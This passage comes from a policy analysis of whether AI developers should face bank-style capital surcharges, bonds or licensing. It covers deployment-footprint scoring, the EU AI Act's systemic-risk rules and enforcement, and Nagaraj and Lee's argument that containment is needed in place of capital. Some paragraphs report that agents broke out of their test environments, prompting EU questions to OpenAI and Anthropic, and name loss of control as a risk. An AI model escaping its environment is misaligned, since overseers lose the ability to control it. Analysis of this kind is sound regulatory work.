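| Interconnectedness | Products and agents built on the model; data, code and suppliers it shares with rival models | Individual firms' records of their suppliers | A map of these links across the sector |
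| Substitutability | Time and cost for customers to move to another model | Individual firms' experience of switching | A standard test, especially for critical services |
| Complexity | Autonomy, permissions and the difficulty of stopping or reversing the model's actions | Developers' documents on tools and permissions | An agreed scale |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Use by customers and critical services abroad | Billing addresses | Use through resellers and cloud companies |

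Size is the easiest part of a model's deployment footprint to measure, because developers that charge by the token already count tokens for billing. But token and user counts are poor guides to harm. An error in agents used by the staff of fifty payment companies would probably do more damage than an error in recipes given to a hundred million people. The number of critical services that depend on a model would be a better guide, but many may use the model through another company's software without the developer knowing.

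Links between developers are harder still to measure. Mehta lists several, including shared training data, cloud companies, software tools and staff who move between laboratories. Bank regulators needed decades of compulsory reports before they could measure such links, and according to Mehta the equivalent AI measurements don't yet exist. The links also affect substitutability, because a customer who switches to a rival gains little if the rival's model learned the same fault from the same data.

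Outside estimates of market share suggest that a few companies dominate. Chin and colleagues put three companies' share of the market for business access to language models at 88% in late 2025. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of deployments to three providers. Both figures come from other reports, and one covers purchases while the other covers deployments, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

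If the three companies' average share of about 29% held in every category, each would score around 2,900 points on the bank scale. JPMorgan Chase, the highest-scoring bank on the list, scores between 430 and 529. The bank cut-off of 130 points corresponds to an average share of 1.3%, so even a minor developer could qualify.

A regulator could redraw the thresholds, but market shares would still not capture growth in the whole market, as is already the case for banks. According to Trout and colleagues, business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025, which would not have raised any score if shares had stayed the same. Mehta's measure of reach has the same limitation because it compares each model with the most widely deployed one. Mehta considers it an advantage that this benchmark changes over time, but it's a drawback for a surcharge, which should reflect the economy's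 growing reliance on AI.

Dividing by fixed totals, as the second US method does for banks, would solve this problem but bring back the dispute over how often to update the totals. A newer model may use many more tokens for the same task, so the token count can rise without anyone relying on the model more.

### Two developers and a missing curve

Suppose a regulator has scored two developers and estimates that a failure at developer A would do $10 billion of harm and a failure at developer B would do $100 billion. If A has a 1% chance of failure each year, the expected-impact method requires B's chance to be 0.1%, so that each has an expected harm of $100 million a year.

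The next step is to work out how much money would reduce B's chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%. The bank formula gives a surcharge of 2.18 × ln(10), or about 5% of risk-weighted assets. But developers don't calculate risk-weighted assets, and the Federal Reserve fitted that formula to banks' profits and losses. No one has fitted a curve that links the money an AI developer posts to the probability that its model does harm.

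Without one, almost any surcharge is possible. Suppose every additional *h* billion dollars halves the chance of failure. Cutting it to a tenth takes 3.32 halvings, because 2 to the power of 3.32 is about 10. B's surcharge then depends entirely on *h*:

| Money that halves the chance of failure | B's surcharge |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3.3 billion |
| $5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| $30 billion | about $100 billion |
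| No amount | No surcharge would be enough |

Bank capital directly lowers the chance of failure by absorbing losses. A developer's capital can lower the chance that a model misreads a dose or attacks a server only if the owners, with more to lose, decide to spend more on safety or hold back a release. The regulator would therefore need to know how owners respond to a larger stake and how much their extra precautions reduce the risk.

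The risk may fall in a sudden step as the owners' stake rises, rather than gradually. In the earlier example, the $300 million safety measure became worthwhile for the owners only once they had $60 billion at stake. Raising their stake from $20 billion to $59 billion would not have changed the risk, but raising it to $60 billion would have halved it.

Historical data is of little use here. The Federal Reserve had decades of bank results to draw on, but there is no record of AI developers posting bonds of different sizes. The record of past attacks might even be misleading. Nagaraj and Lee show that attackers who want profit may prefer small, easy targets, while those who want disruption go for the shared model. The incident record would then consist mostly of minor attacks until a major one happened, so it would be a poor guide to how likely a major attack was.

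Limiting A and B to the same expected harm also holds B to a stricter standard per customer. Ten developers like A might serve as many people as B and would together cause $1 billion of expected harm a year, but B would be allowed only $100 million. If harm grew in proportion to the number of customers, a flat rate per customer would be enough. The stricter standard makes sense only if one loss of $100 billion is worse than ten separate losses of $10 billion.

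One large loss is probably worse than ten smaller losses at different times, because it is more likely to set off further economic damage. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage that could erase several trillion dollars of economic output by triggering a slowdown and a sudden withdrawal of insurance cover. They compare the withdrawal to the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, and the scenario depends on a chain of events, so the multitrillion-dollar loss is a possibility rather than a forecast.

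The harm from B's failure is also hard to estimate in this scenario. B needs 3.3 halvings if the regulator counts only the direct damage. Counting $3 trillion of lost output as well would make B's failure about 310 times as harmful as A's, and B would need 8.3 halvings. With *h* at $5 billion, the surcharge would rise from $16.6 billion to about $41 billion.

A regulator could avoid the missing curve by requiring each developer to post a bond equal to the full harm its failure would cause, $10 billion for A and $100 billion for B. The owners would then lose as much from a failure as everyone else combined, so they would have reason to buy every precaution worth its cost, and the bond would provide money for the victims. The regulator would need only an estimate of the harm to set the bond. But the bond would usually be much larger than the surcharge set by the expected-impact method, even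 though the regulator would know no more about how much safer it made the model.

### Would rough scores be good enough?

Mehta accepts that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. Auditors can check a bank's capital because its balance sheet must add up, but no such accounts exist for a model's capabilities. Investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's risk, and Mehta sees no similar market signal for a laboratory. Capabilities can also change within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors little time to react. If buffers fail in a financial crisis, a central bank can lend freely, but nothing comparable could stop a misaligned system that had already spread.

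These differences lead to an objection that Mehta raises. The scheme's scores are estimates built on other estimates, and its ratios and tiers could make guesses look rigorous. Enforcement is another weakness, because neither of the US agencies Mehta has in mind can compel developers to report incidents. Mehta therefore proposes starting with a voluntary trial.

Supporters reply that the scheme shares the purpose of the bank rules but not their form, and that the scores are a first attempt that can be corrected during the trial. Banks' risk-weighted assets are also imperfect estimates, and regulators still find them useful. Having to write down an estimate, defend it to outsiders and act on it has some value even if the estimate is rough.

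This is a reasonable answer for Mehta's own buffers. If ECAR overstates the danger of Model X, the laboratory pays for an unnecessary audit, which may still find something useful, and some new users have to wait. The same error in a monetary surcharge could tie up billions of dollars for no benefit, and understating the danger would leave too little money to compensate victims. A regulator therefore needs much better evidence to demand $16.6 billion than to demand another 412 hours of testing.

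The planned trial would not show whether a model with twice the ECAR does twice the harm. Mehta proposes exercises in which teams respond to staged emergencies, such as an insider stealing a laboratory's agent. The exercises would measure how quickly the right people hear of a problem, how long an intruder stays in the system and how many fixes the laboratories adopt.

Before charging developers, a regulator could score models by deployment footprint for several years and check whether higher scores went with more frequent or more costly incidents. It would learn about small failures first, since there are more of them. The $100 billion failures that justify a surcharge would probably be too rare to test whether the scores predict them.

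## The case for supervision without a capital charge: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a category called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and one of the criteria for entering it is the number of users a model has, including businesses. Developers of these models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to post any money.

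### How a model enters the category

The category depends on three definitions in Article 3 of the Act. A general-purpose model is trained on a large amount of data, can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products. "High-impact capabilities" match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to those capabilities that significantly affects the Union market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

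There are two ways in, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model enters directly if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or elementary calculations. Otherwise the Commission, the Union's executive, can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must then consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

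- the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, autonomy and access to tools
- reach in the Union's market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

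A model that crosses 10²⁵ operations is presumed to belong in the category unless its developer can show otherwise. But a model that reaches 10,000 business users is presumed to meet only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test for high-impact capabilities or learning that it will. A planned 20-week training run that uses 10²⁴ operations a week would cross the threshold after ten weeks, but the two weeks for notification start as soon as the developer knows that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance.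 If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

### A powerful model with few users, and a weaker one with many

Suppose Model P took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, thirty times the threshold, and only 200 European research companies use it. The law presumes that it poses systemic risk. Having few customers is a weak defence, because the definition of systemic risk covers harm to health or security as well as reach, and a single customer could misuse the model. If Model P later gains 200,000 business customers, its developer will have the same duties as before.

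The Act may not apply at all to a model that its developer never intends to sell, like the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. Mehta notes that the Act imposes some duties before a model reaches the market, but that purely internal tools remain largely outside formal regulation.

Training Model W took 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, but 40,000 European businesses and 30 million people use it. Its developer doesn't have to notify the Commission unless the model matches the most advanced ones by some measure other than training compute. Model W has four times as many business users as the law requires to presume high reach, but it enters the systemic-risk category only if the Commission designates it.

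The Commission probably could not do so on reach alone. *Recital 111* of the Act (European Commission) treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3 ties every systemic risk to those capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) concludes that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for designation. On that reading, Model W could not be designated. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, considers it legally feasible to use reach as one criterion among others.

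A recital can help interpret a law but can't override its articles, which favours the stricter reading. But that reading makes the words "or an impact" in Article 51 nearly redundant. No published decision appears to have settled the question.

Röttger and colleagues also doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe. They are concerned about bias, such as a chat assistant that nudges millions of people towards one side of a political question. They expect this to be less severe than the dangers of frontier capabilities, but think it is almost certainly happening already. They leave out models in critical settings such as hospitals and financial systems, so they don't answer the common-shock argument. If Model W approved payments for 40,000 businesses, one fault could stop all of them from paying their suppliers on the same day.

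### What the developer must do

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models in the category. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the first two, which are to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. The developer must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

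The duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Union published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The chapter on safety and security lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. The Hugging Face attack involved at least two of these.

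The Code lists reach as one of several characteristics that can make a risk systemic, so a careful developer would consider its number of users when assessing a risk. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a formula for increasing testing with the number of users, or requires a bond, extra capital or insurance from developers of any size.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require measures to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability on the market or withdraw it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step, with the formal powers held in reserve.

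Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with €40 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. Turnover usually grows with deployment, so the maximum fine loosely tracks how widely a developer's models are used. But a fine punishes a breach of the rules, and the money does not go to victims. A developer that complied fully with the Act would owe no fine even if its model caused billions of euros of damage, though it would forfeit any bond it had posted to cover that damage.

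The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.) One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

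On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had broken out of their test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

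No fine or withdrawal appears to have followed by early December. Four months is too short to judge the regime, but supervision depends on timely information, and the Commission evidently wasn't getting enough of it.

### A dangerous product or an important firm

For banks, "systemic" describes the damage that a firm's failure would do to others, whereas the AI Act applies the word to individual models, based mainly on their capabilities. A developer could offer ten models, each with 9,000 business users in the Union, and none would meet the presumption of high reach, even if all ten had learned the same fault from the same data. A surcharge on the firm would take into account all of its business customers, up to 90,000 in total.

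The Act is also not designed for a developer that runs out of money. If a developer went bankrupt and switched off its servers, thousands of businesses could lose a service they rely on, even if the model had done nothing harmful. The bank surcharge is meant to make such failures less likely, and it rises with a bank's importance, whereas an AI developer's duties stay the same after designation.

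### Why supervise instead of charging?

The strength of the Act's approach is that a supervisor can act on a danger directly. In the earlier example, the owners would buy the $300 million safety measure only if a capital requirement raised their stake from $20 billion to $60 billion. A supervisor who knows about the measure can order it without tying up another $40 billion.

The threat of a fine may be enough to make the owners take the measure. It costs them $300 million and saves them $100 million in expected losses, so they will take it if the expected fine for not doing so is more than $200 million. A developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion faces a maximum fine of $300 million, or 3% of turnover, so the threat is enough if the chance of getting caught is above two in three. If the chance is one in three, the developer would need a turnover above $20 billion.

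Testing suits software particularly well because a developer that finds a fault in a model's weights can correct it for every customer it serves. Testing also doesn't require the regulator to know how the chance of harm changes with the amount of money a developer posts, for which no estimate is available.

Supervision does require knowledge of the model. The supervisor has to know that the $300 million measure exists and that it works, and the developer is likely to know more about both. A large enough bond would give the owners a reason to look for such measures themselves, including ones that no regulator had thought of. Virkkunen says developers don't always know what their agents are doing, and a bigger stake would at least give them a reason to find out.

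Duties that stay the same as reach grows are also hard to defend on the Act's own logic. In the example, halving the chance of the fault is worth $50 a year for each customer. That comes to $300 million a year at six million customers and $3 billion at sixty million, so a precaution may be worth its cost only for the larger deployment. The AI Office could ask more of developers of widely used models under the general duty to mitigate risk, but this depends on its judgment in each case.

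### Criticisms of the definition

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act's definition leaves out how a failure spreads from one part of a system to the rest, which decades of research on finance found to matter. A small model built deep into critical infrastructure may fall outside the definition, even though a huge model that hardly anyone relies on falls within it.

Hacker and colleagues use hallucinations, or false answers, as an example. In one study they cite, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 40%, against 29% for its successor, GPT-4. At those rates, GPT-3.5 would give 400,000 false answers to a million questions, while GPT-4 would give 29 million to a hundred million questions and do far more damage in total. But the Act covers only risks specific to advanced capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues take to mean risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced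 models. Since GPT-4 has the lower error rate, hallucinations might qualify only if its mistakes were more convincing or more harmful.

They also warn that a model could lose its status when newer models overtake it, even if just as many people still depend on it. The compute threshold is a fixed number, so this won't happen automatically, but it could happen if the European Commission raised the threshold. The Commission says it may do so to keep singling out the most advanced models.

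Two further complaints concern which harms count. The Code leaves discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights off its list of four specified risks, although developers must still consider them when they look for other risks. The Act also requires an effect on the Union market, which is an awkward test for damage to democracy or the environment. Hacker and colleagues would drop this requirement. A surcharge would raise a similar problem, because someone would have to price such damage before charging for it.

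They point to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a better model. It imposes extra duties on any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, however advanced its technology. They would define systemic risk from AI broadly and then state separately which developers owe duties, using thresholds such as computing power, capability or company size. Neither the Act nor their proposal involves capital. They also describe risks that arise when several developers' models fail together, for example because the models learned from similar data. A surcharge that scored each developer separately could miss those risks too.

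### Supervising the suppliers that banks depend on

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already designate technology companies based on how much others depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the European supervisors of banks, insurers and markets can designate a supplier as "critical". They consider how its failure would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions and how hard it would be to replace. The first list, from November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

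Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. For a supplier with annual turnover of $36.5 billion, that is up to $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million over six months.

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a "critical third party" if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then require it to test its resilience and report incidents.

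Neither regime requires the supplier to hold capital. This makes sense for an outage, because customers mainly need the service back and capital doesn't restore it. Banks must also hold their own capital against operational losses, so they already have some money to cover a supplier's failure. Hospitals and most other businesses that use AI have no such requirement. A harmful act by a model also differs from an outage, because restoring the service doesn't recover stolen money or undo a wrong dose.

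### The new liability rules

The revised Product Liability Directive gives some victims a stronger claim to compensation. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A developer can be liable for a defective model inside another company's product, and for defects that its later updates introduce.

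Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A patient who received the wrong dose might have a claim, but the thousand businesses that each lost $10,000 in the earlier example would not.

The Directive doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold capital. If the liable company is insolvent, member states may choose to use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. A developer may therefore owe more than before without being able to pay any more, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

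### Which Annex XIII data could feed a surcharge?

Most of the Annex XIII criteria describe what went into a model or what it can do. Only two measure deployment:

| Annex XIII data | Possible use in a surcharge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registered business users | Size of the footprint | A bakery counts as much as a payment company |
| Registered end-users | Size of the footprint | Excludes people affected by the model who never use it |
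| Autonomy and tools | Difficulty of stopping or reversing the model's actions | No agreed scale |
| Parameters, training data, computing power, kinds of input and output | Rough guide to capability | Unrelated to how many people rely on the model |

Even user counts are hard to get right. Suppose a developer has 12,000 business customers that connect their own software to its model, and one of them runs a tax app with five million users. The developer's records list only the 12,000 customers as users. At the first section's illustrative rate of $500 million per ten million users, the surcharge would be $600,000. Counting the app's users as well would raise it to about $251 million.

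Röttger and colleagues propose a workable system in which every company that gives people access to a model, including the maker of the tax app, would report its monthly users to the regulator. The regulator would then add up the totals for each model. To leave out one-off visitors, companies would count only people who send more than a set number of requests. Röttger and colleagues expect hundreds of companies to have to report, and suggest that reach might start to matter at millions of users. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and public figures such as download counts because these measure popularity, not use. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports.

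These reports would still not show which users run critical services or how easily they could switch. For finance, part of this information already exists because the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, recording which ones support critical functions and how hard each would be to replace. An AI regulator could use these registers to see where banks and insurers depend on the same model, but would need similar records from hospitals, power companies and other critical services.

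## The case that capital cannot cover AI harm

Nagaraj and Lee want a charge that rises with reliance on a shared model, but they also argue that nothing can do for AI agents what capital does for banks. In their view, money cannot absorb some of the harm agents cause, so regulators should make that harm impossible instead of asking developers to hold funds against it.

### Three conditions for capital

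Suppose a bank loses $2 million on a property loan and $1 million to fraud. Both losses are in dollars, so the bank can add them up. Its capital absorbs $3 million of losses, whatever their source, and if the owners put in another $3 million, the bank is back where it started. According to Nagaraj and Lee, capital works because three conditions hold: losses share a unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of any loss, and money added later can repair the loss.

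Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm by AI agents breaks all three. In a single session, an agent might leak a customer's password, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. They see no defensible rate for converting an exposed record or a compliance breach into dollars, and they think anyone who sets one is hiding a value judgement in a number. They would set a separate limit for each kind of harm and assign each to a different department, such as money to the treasury and data to the privacy office. Some limits would be absolute. A single dollar total can't express an absolute limit, because someone could choose to pay any penalty, however large.

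They argue that the second condition fails because the protection against a harmful agent is containment, which includes human review, the ability to undo an action, and limits on what the agent can reach. Unlike dollars, these controls aren't interchangeable, so a company with spare reviewers can't use them to reverse a payment.

The third condition fails because some harm is permanent. Nobody can take back a dataset once thieves have copied it, and a reserve fund can't restore a destroyed system. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a buffer of any size is the wrong kind of tool for such harm.

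### The axiom they reject

In the mathematics of bank risk, a risk measure ρ turns an uncertain loss *X* into the amount of capital that would make it acceptable. The standard measures obey an axiom called translation invariance, under which adding *m* of capital lowers the remaining requirement by exactly *m*:

ρ(*X* with *m* of capital) = ρ(*X*) − *m*

If a portfolio requires $10 million, each million the bank puts in reduces the shortfall by the same amount. The first $3 million leaves a shortfall of $7 million, and another $3 million reduces it to $4 million.

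Containment, by contrast, has diminishing returns. Nagaraj and Lee simulated half a million sessions with customer-service agents and measured how gradually adding human review changed the loss that only one session in a hundred exceeds. Review reduced this loss by $4,056 per unit at first, but by only $589 per unit at the end. Reviewers check the most suspicious actions first, and they can't keep up when many actions look suspicious at once. Nagaraj and Lee therefore drop the axiom, and their risk measure gives a set of acceptable combinations of controls instead of a sum of money.

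However, the simulation shows only that adding a reviewer isn't equivalent to adding a dollar of capital. If an agent misdirects $80,000, a developer with $80,000 in reserve can repay all of it, and the last dollar of the reserve covers as much loss as the first. The axiom fails in this framework because containment has replaced capital. That may be a good way to manage agents, but it doesn't show that capital can no longer cover losses in dollars.

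### Why only prevention meets the limit

Nagaraj and Lee's main result about irreversible harm compares three controls: reviewing actions, reversing them, and preventing them by making a whole class of action impossible. The company sets a limit of $2,500 on the average financial loss in the worst 1% of sessions. A catastrophic action costs at least θ and occurs with probability *p*, and neither review nor reversal can affect it. Without prevention, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least

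θ × *p* / 0.01

as long as *p* is no more than 1%. With θ at $50,000 and *p* at about 0.59%, this comes to nearly $30,000, about twelve times the limit. More reviewers would reduce other losses but not this one. In the simulation, the lowest achievable figure was about $148,000, because the typical catastrophic transfer was $80,000 and some were much larger. The cheapest combination of controls that met every limit prevented about 99% of the catastrophic harm.

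For a payment agent, prevention could mean removing its authority to make large irrevocable transfers and sending them through a separate system with its own approval step.

The result depends on the assumption that review can't stop the catastrophic action. Nagaraj and Lee concede that this is true of only some systems and that their result is not a universal law. But the conclusion holds even if the assumption is quite far off. If review stopped 90% of catastrophic transfers, the $148,000 would fall to about $14,800, still almost six times the limit. Review would have to stop more than 98% of them to meet the limit.

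Whether review and reversal can keep losses within the limit also depends on how loss is measured. When Nagaraj and Lee applied the $2,500 limit to the loss exceeded in one session in a hundred, 53% of the combinations of review and reversal they tried met it. But when they applied it to the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions, they found that review and reversal could not meet it. The average is the better measure here because it accounts for how large the worst losses are.

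A more serious problem is that the theorem can't show that capital fails, because capital is not one of the three controls. The "catastrophe" in the example is also a loss of money. In an earlier version of the simulation, in which reviewers could stop some of these transfers, about 660 per million sessions still got through. At $80,000 each, the losses would total about $53 million, or $53 a session. A company that could afford this could repay every victim, although preventing the transfers would probably be much cheaper.

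Nagaraj and Lee treat such a transfer as irreversible because nobody can claw it back, which is also true of many ordinary bank losses. When a borrower defaults and has nothing left, the bank can't recover the money. Capital only ensures that the bank's owners, rather than its depositors, bear the loss. Likewise, a developer can repay a customer from its own funds even if the thief keeps the original payment. The third condition therefore rules out capital only where no payment can make the victim whole, as with a death, and the theorem's example includes no such harm.

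### The shared loss that never averages out

The argument so far concerns a single agent. Nagaraj and Lee's second chapter asks what happens to the risk when many agents share a model. Suppose each agent has ordinary losses that average μ and are unrelated to the other agents' losses. With probability *p*, a common shock also strikes and costs every agent *M*. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in the worst fraction *s* of cases approaches

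μ + *M p* / *s*

as long as *p* is no more than *s*. The average over all cases is only μ + *M p*.

If ordinary losses average $150 per agent and there is a 3% chance of a shock that costs every agent $1,000, the average loss is $180 per agent. In the worst 5% of cases the average is $750, because the shock accounts for three of those five percentage points and so adds an average of $600. This figure is about the same for a large fleet of any size, so the total is about $750,000 for a thousand agents and $750 million for a million. If each agent instead had a separate 3% chance of losing the $1,000, the average in the worst 5% of cases would fall towards $180 per agent as the fleet grew.

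These amounts have the same proportions as Nagaraj and Lee's example, which has no units. Their simulation of 2,048 agents came within 0.33% of the formula's result. This supports the mathematics but is not evidence about real deployments, because the parameters are illustrative.

On its own, this theorem is an argument for more capital. Nagaraj and Lee point out that it matches the standard model of bank credit risk, in which a recession can hit many borrowers at once. Banks need capital partly because lending to more borrowers doesn't protect them from a recession. A regulator who knew *M* and μ could calculate how much money a developer would need after a shock ($1,150 per agent in the example).

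The theorem is an argument against capital only when the shared harm is also irreversible. For that case, Nagaraj and Lee multiply the shared part of the loss by *g*(1 − *c*), where *g* is the fraction of agents exposed to the shock and *c* is the strength of prevention. Detecting the harm afterwards does not reduce this loss. In their example, halving the exposed fraction cuts the loss per agent in the worst cases from 0.304 to 0.157, where 1 is the loss from one catastrophic action. A developer could reduce exposure by releasing an update to a few customers first, so that a fault doesn't reach everyone at once.

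Even where capital could cover the harm, averages are a poor guide to how much a developer needs. In the customer-service simulation, multiplying the average chance of a harmful action by its average severity and reach gives an expected loss of $838 a session. The true expected loss is $1,775, because one attack can make harmful actions more likely, harder to undo and wider in reach at once. One session in a thousand costs more than $373,000.

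A surcharge on each model could also miss the shared risk that arises when agents run on entirely different models but copy one another more under stress. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, scaled to the same $150 of ordinary losses, the average loss is $173 per agent, but in the worst 5% of cases it is $292, however many agents there are. This risk would not be visible in any developer's footprint. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that agents copy one another more under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has yet tested it.

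### Licensing before compensation

An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams makes a similar case without the mathematics. It argues that insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do after a catastrophe. It concludes that the government should license advanced AI before developers deploy it, as it has licensed private nuclear power since 1954.

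The article responds to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. It calls for a moratorium on such offerings by developers of the most advanced models until Congress passes a licensing law. A licence would require independent testing before deployment and give the government power to pause training or deployment. No contract could override that power. The article cites a report that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. A company with such commitments has a strong reason not to pause, even if its own safety researchers recommend pausing.

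The case for licensing first is convincing for human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. It's weaker for the other disasters that the article calls catastrophic. An accident that killed a thousand people would leave families who needed support and businesses that needed to rebuild. The article seems to accept this, since it would make insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms" a condition of the licence, which is close to a bond requirement. A licensing authority can also approve a dangerous model by mistake, and the model's victims would then need compensation.

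### Harms that money can cover

Courts already put a dollar value on injury and death. If a patient dies because a model recommended the wrong dose, damages can replace the family's lost income, provided the developer can pay. Nagaraj and Lee are right that the amount involves a value judgement, but if nobody made one, the family would get nothing. Courts make that judgement openly, and the parties can appeal it. A regulator setting a capital requirement could use court awards instead of inventing its own exchange rate between harm and money.

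According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers also generally expect existing policies, both developers' liability insurance and other businesses' own insurance, to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far. This is only an expectation about future claims, and insurers appear ready to exclude AI from some policies. It is also weak evidence that insurance would cover a catastrophe much larger than any harm insurers have seen from AI.

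Many shared failures would be outages. If a model stops working for a day and a shop loses $5,000 in profit, a payment of $5,000 leaves the shop about where it would have been. If ten thousand shops lose the same amount, the developer needs $50 million, but all three conditions for capital still hold. Nagaraj and Lee themselves count a service outage as reversible in their example of a fleet of coding agents, because engineers can undo the change that caused it. An outage at a hospital could do irreversible harm, since a patient might die before the service came back.

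The three conditions therefore work better as a way of sorting harms than as a reason to reject capital for AI altogether. Capital can cover outages and stolen money. It can pay compensation for a death or a leaked medical record, although it can't undo either, and it can do nothing about extinction.

### Money as a buffer and money as a price

A charge on a developer can change its behaviour without covering the harm, just as a speeding fine gives drivers a reason to slow down even though it doesn't heal anyone. Money held as a buffer must be enough to pay for the loss, but a charge meant to change behaviour need only reflect the expected harm that a decision adds for other people.

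The buffer needed to cover an attack can be much larger than the charge needed to price the added risk. In Nagaraj and Lee's attack model, sixty agents that share a model face a 3% chance of a successful attack, and one more agent raises that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Suppose a successful attack costs $10,000 per agent. A buffer for the original sixty would need $600,000, but the new agent adds only $300 to their expected losses (60 × $10,000 × 0.0005). If every agent paid a $300 charge, the regulator would collect about $18,000, far too little to compensate everyone after an attack. The charge would still deter a business from adding an agent if it gained less than $300 by doing so.

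Nagaraj and Lee's proposed surcharge is a price of this kind. They describe the added risk as an externality, a cost that one firm's choice imposes on others, and call pricing it "textbook macroprudential design". A price doesn't have to offset a loss or compensate for it, so the second and third conditions don't apply, and the proposal doesn't contradict their claim that capital can't absorb irreversible harm.

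The $300 charge still depends on valuing a successful attack at $10,000 per agent. If the attack exposes medical records or kills patients, someone has to convert those harms into dollars, which Nagaraj and Lee say nobody can defensibly do. A regulator could avoid the conversion by setting a target, such as no model serving more than 30% of payment companies, and raising the charge until the largest model's share fell to that level. This would fit with the caps on reliance that Nagaraj and Lee also want, but choosing 30% would be a value judgement too.

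The bank surcharge provides a buffer for the bank's own losses and gives the bank a reason to shrink, but it was never a fund for compensating everyone else. Nagaraj and Lee's argument therefore weakens the case for a surcharge less than it first appears to. An AI surcharge would still have to prevent harm mainly through the cost it imposes, because a developer's capital makes its models safer only if it changes the owners' decisions.

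For the most extreme harms, it also matters when the developer pays. A bond deters the owners because they expect to lose it if something goes wrong. If a model killed everyone, the owners would lose everything whether or not they had posted a bond, so a larger bond would give them no further reason to avoid that outcome. A yearly fee would cost them money beforehand, and a higher fee for more dangerous models could influence what they build. But to set that fee, a regulator would have to know how dangerous each model was, just as a licensing authority would.

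## The case for pooling the risk through insurance and shared liability

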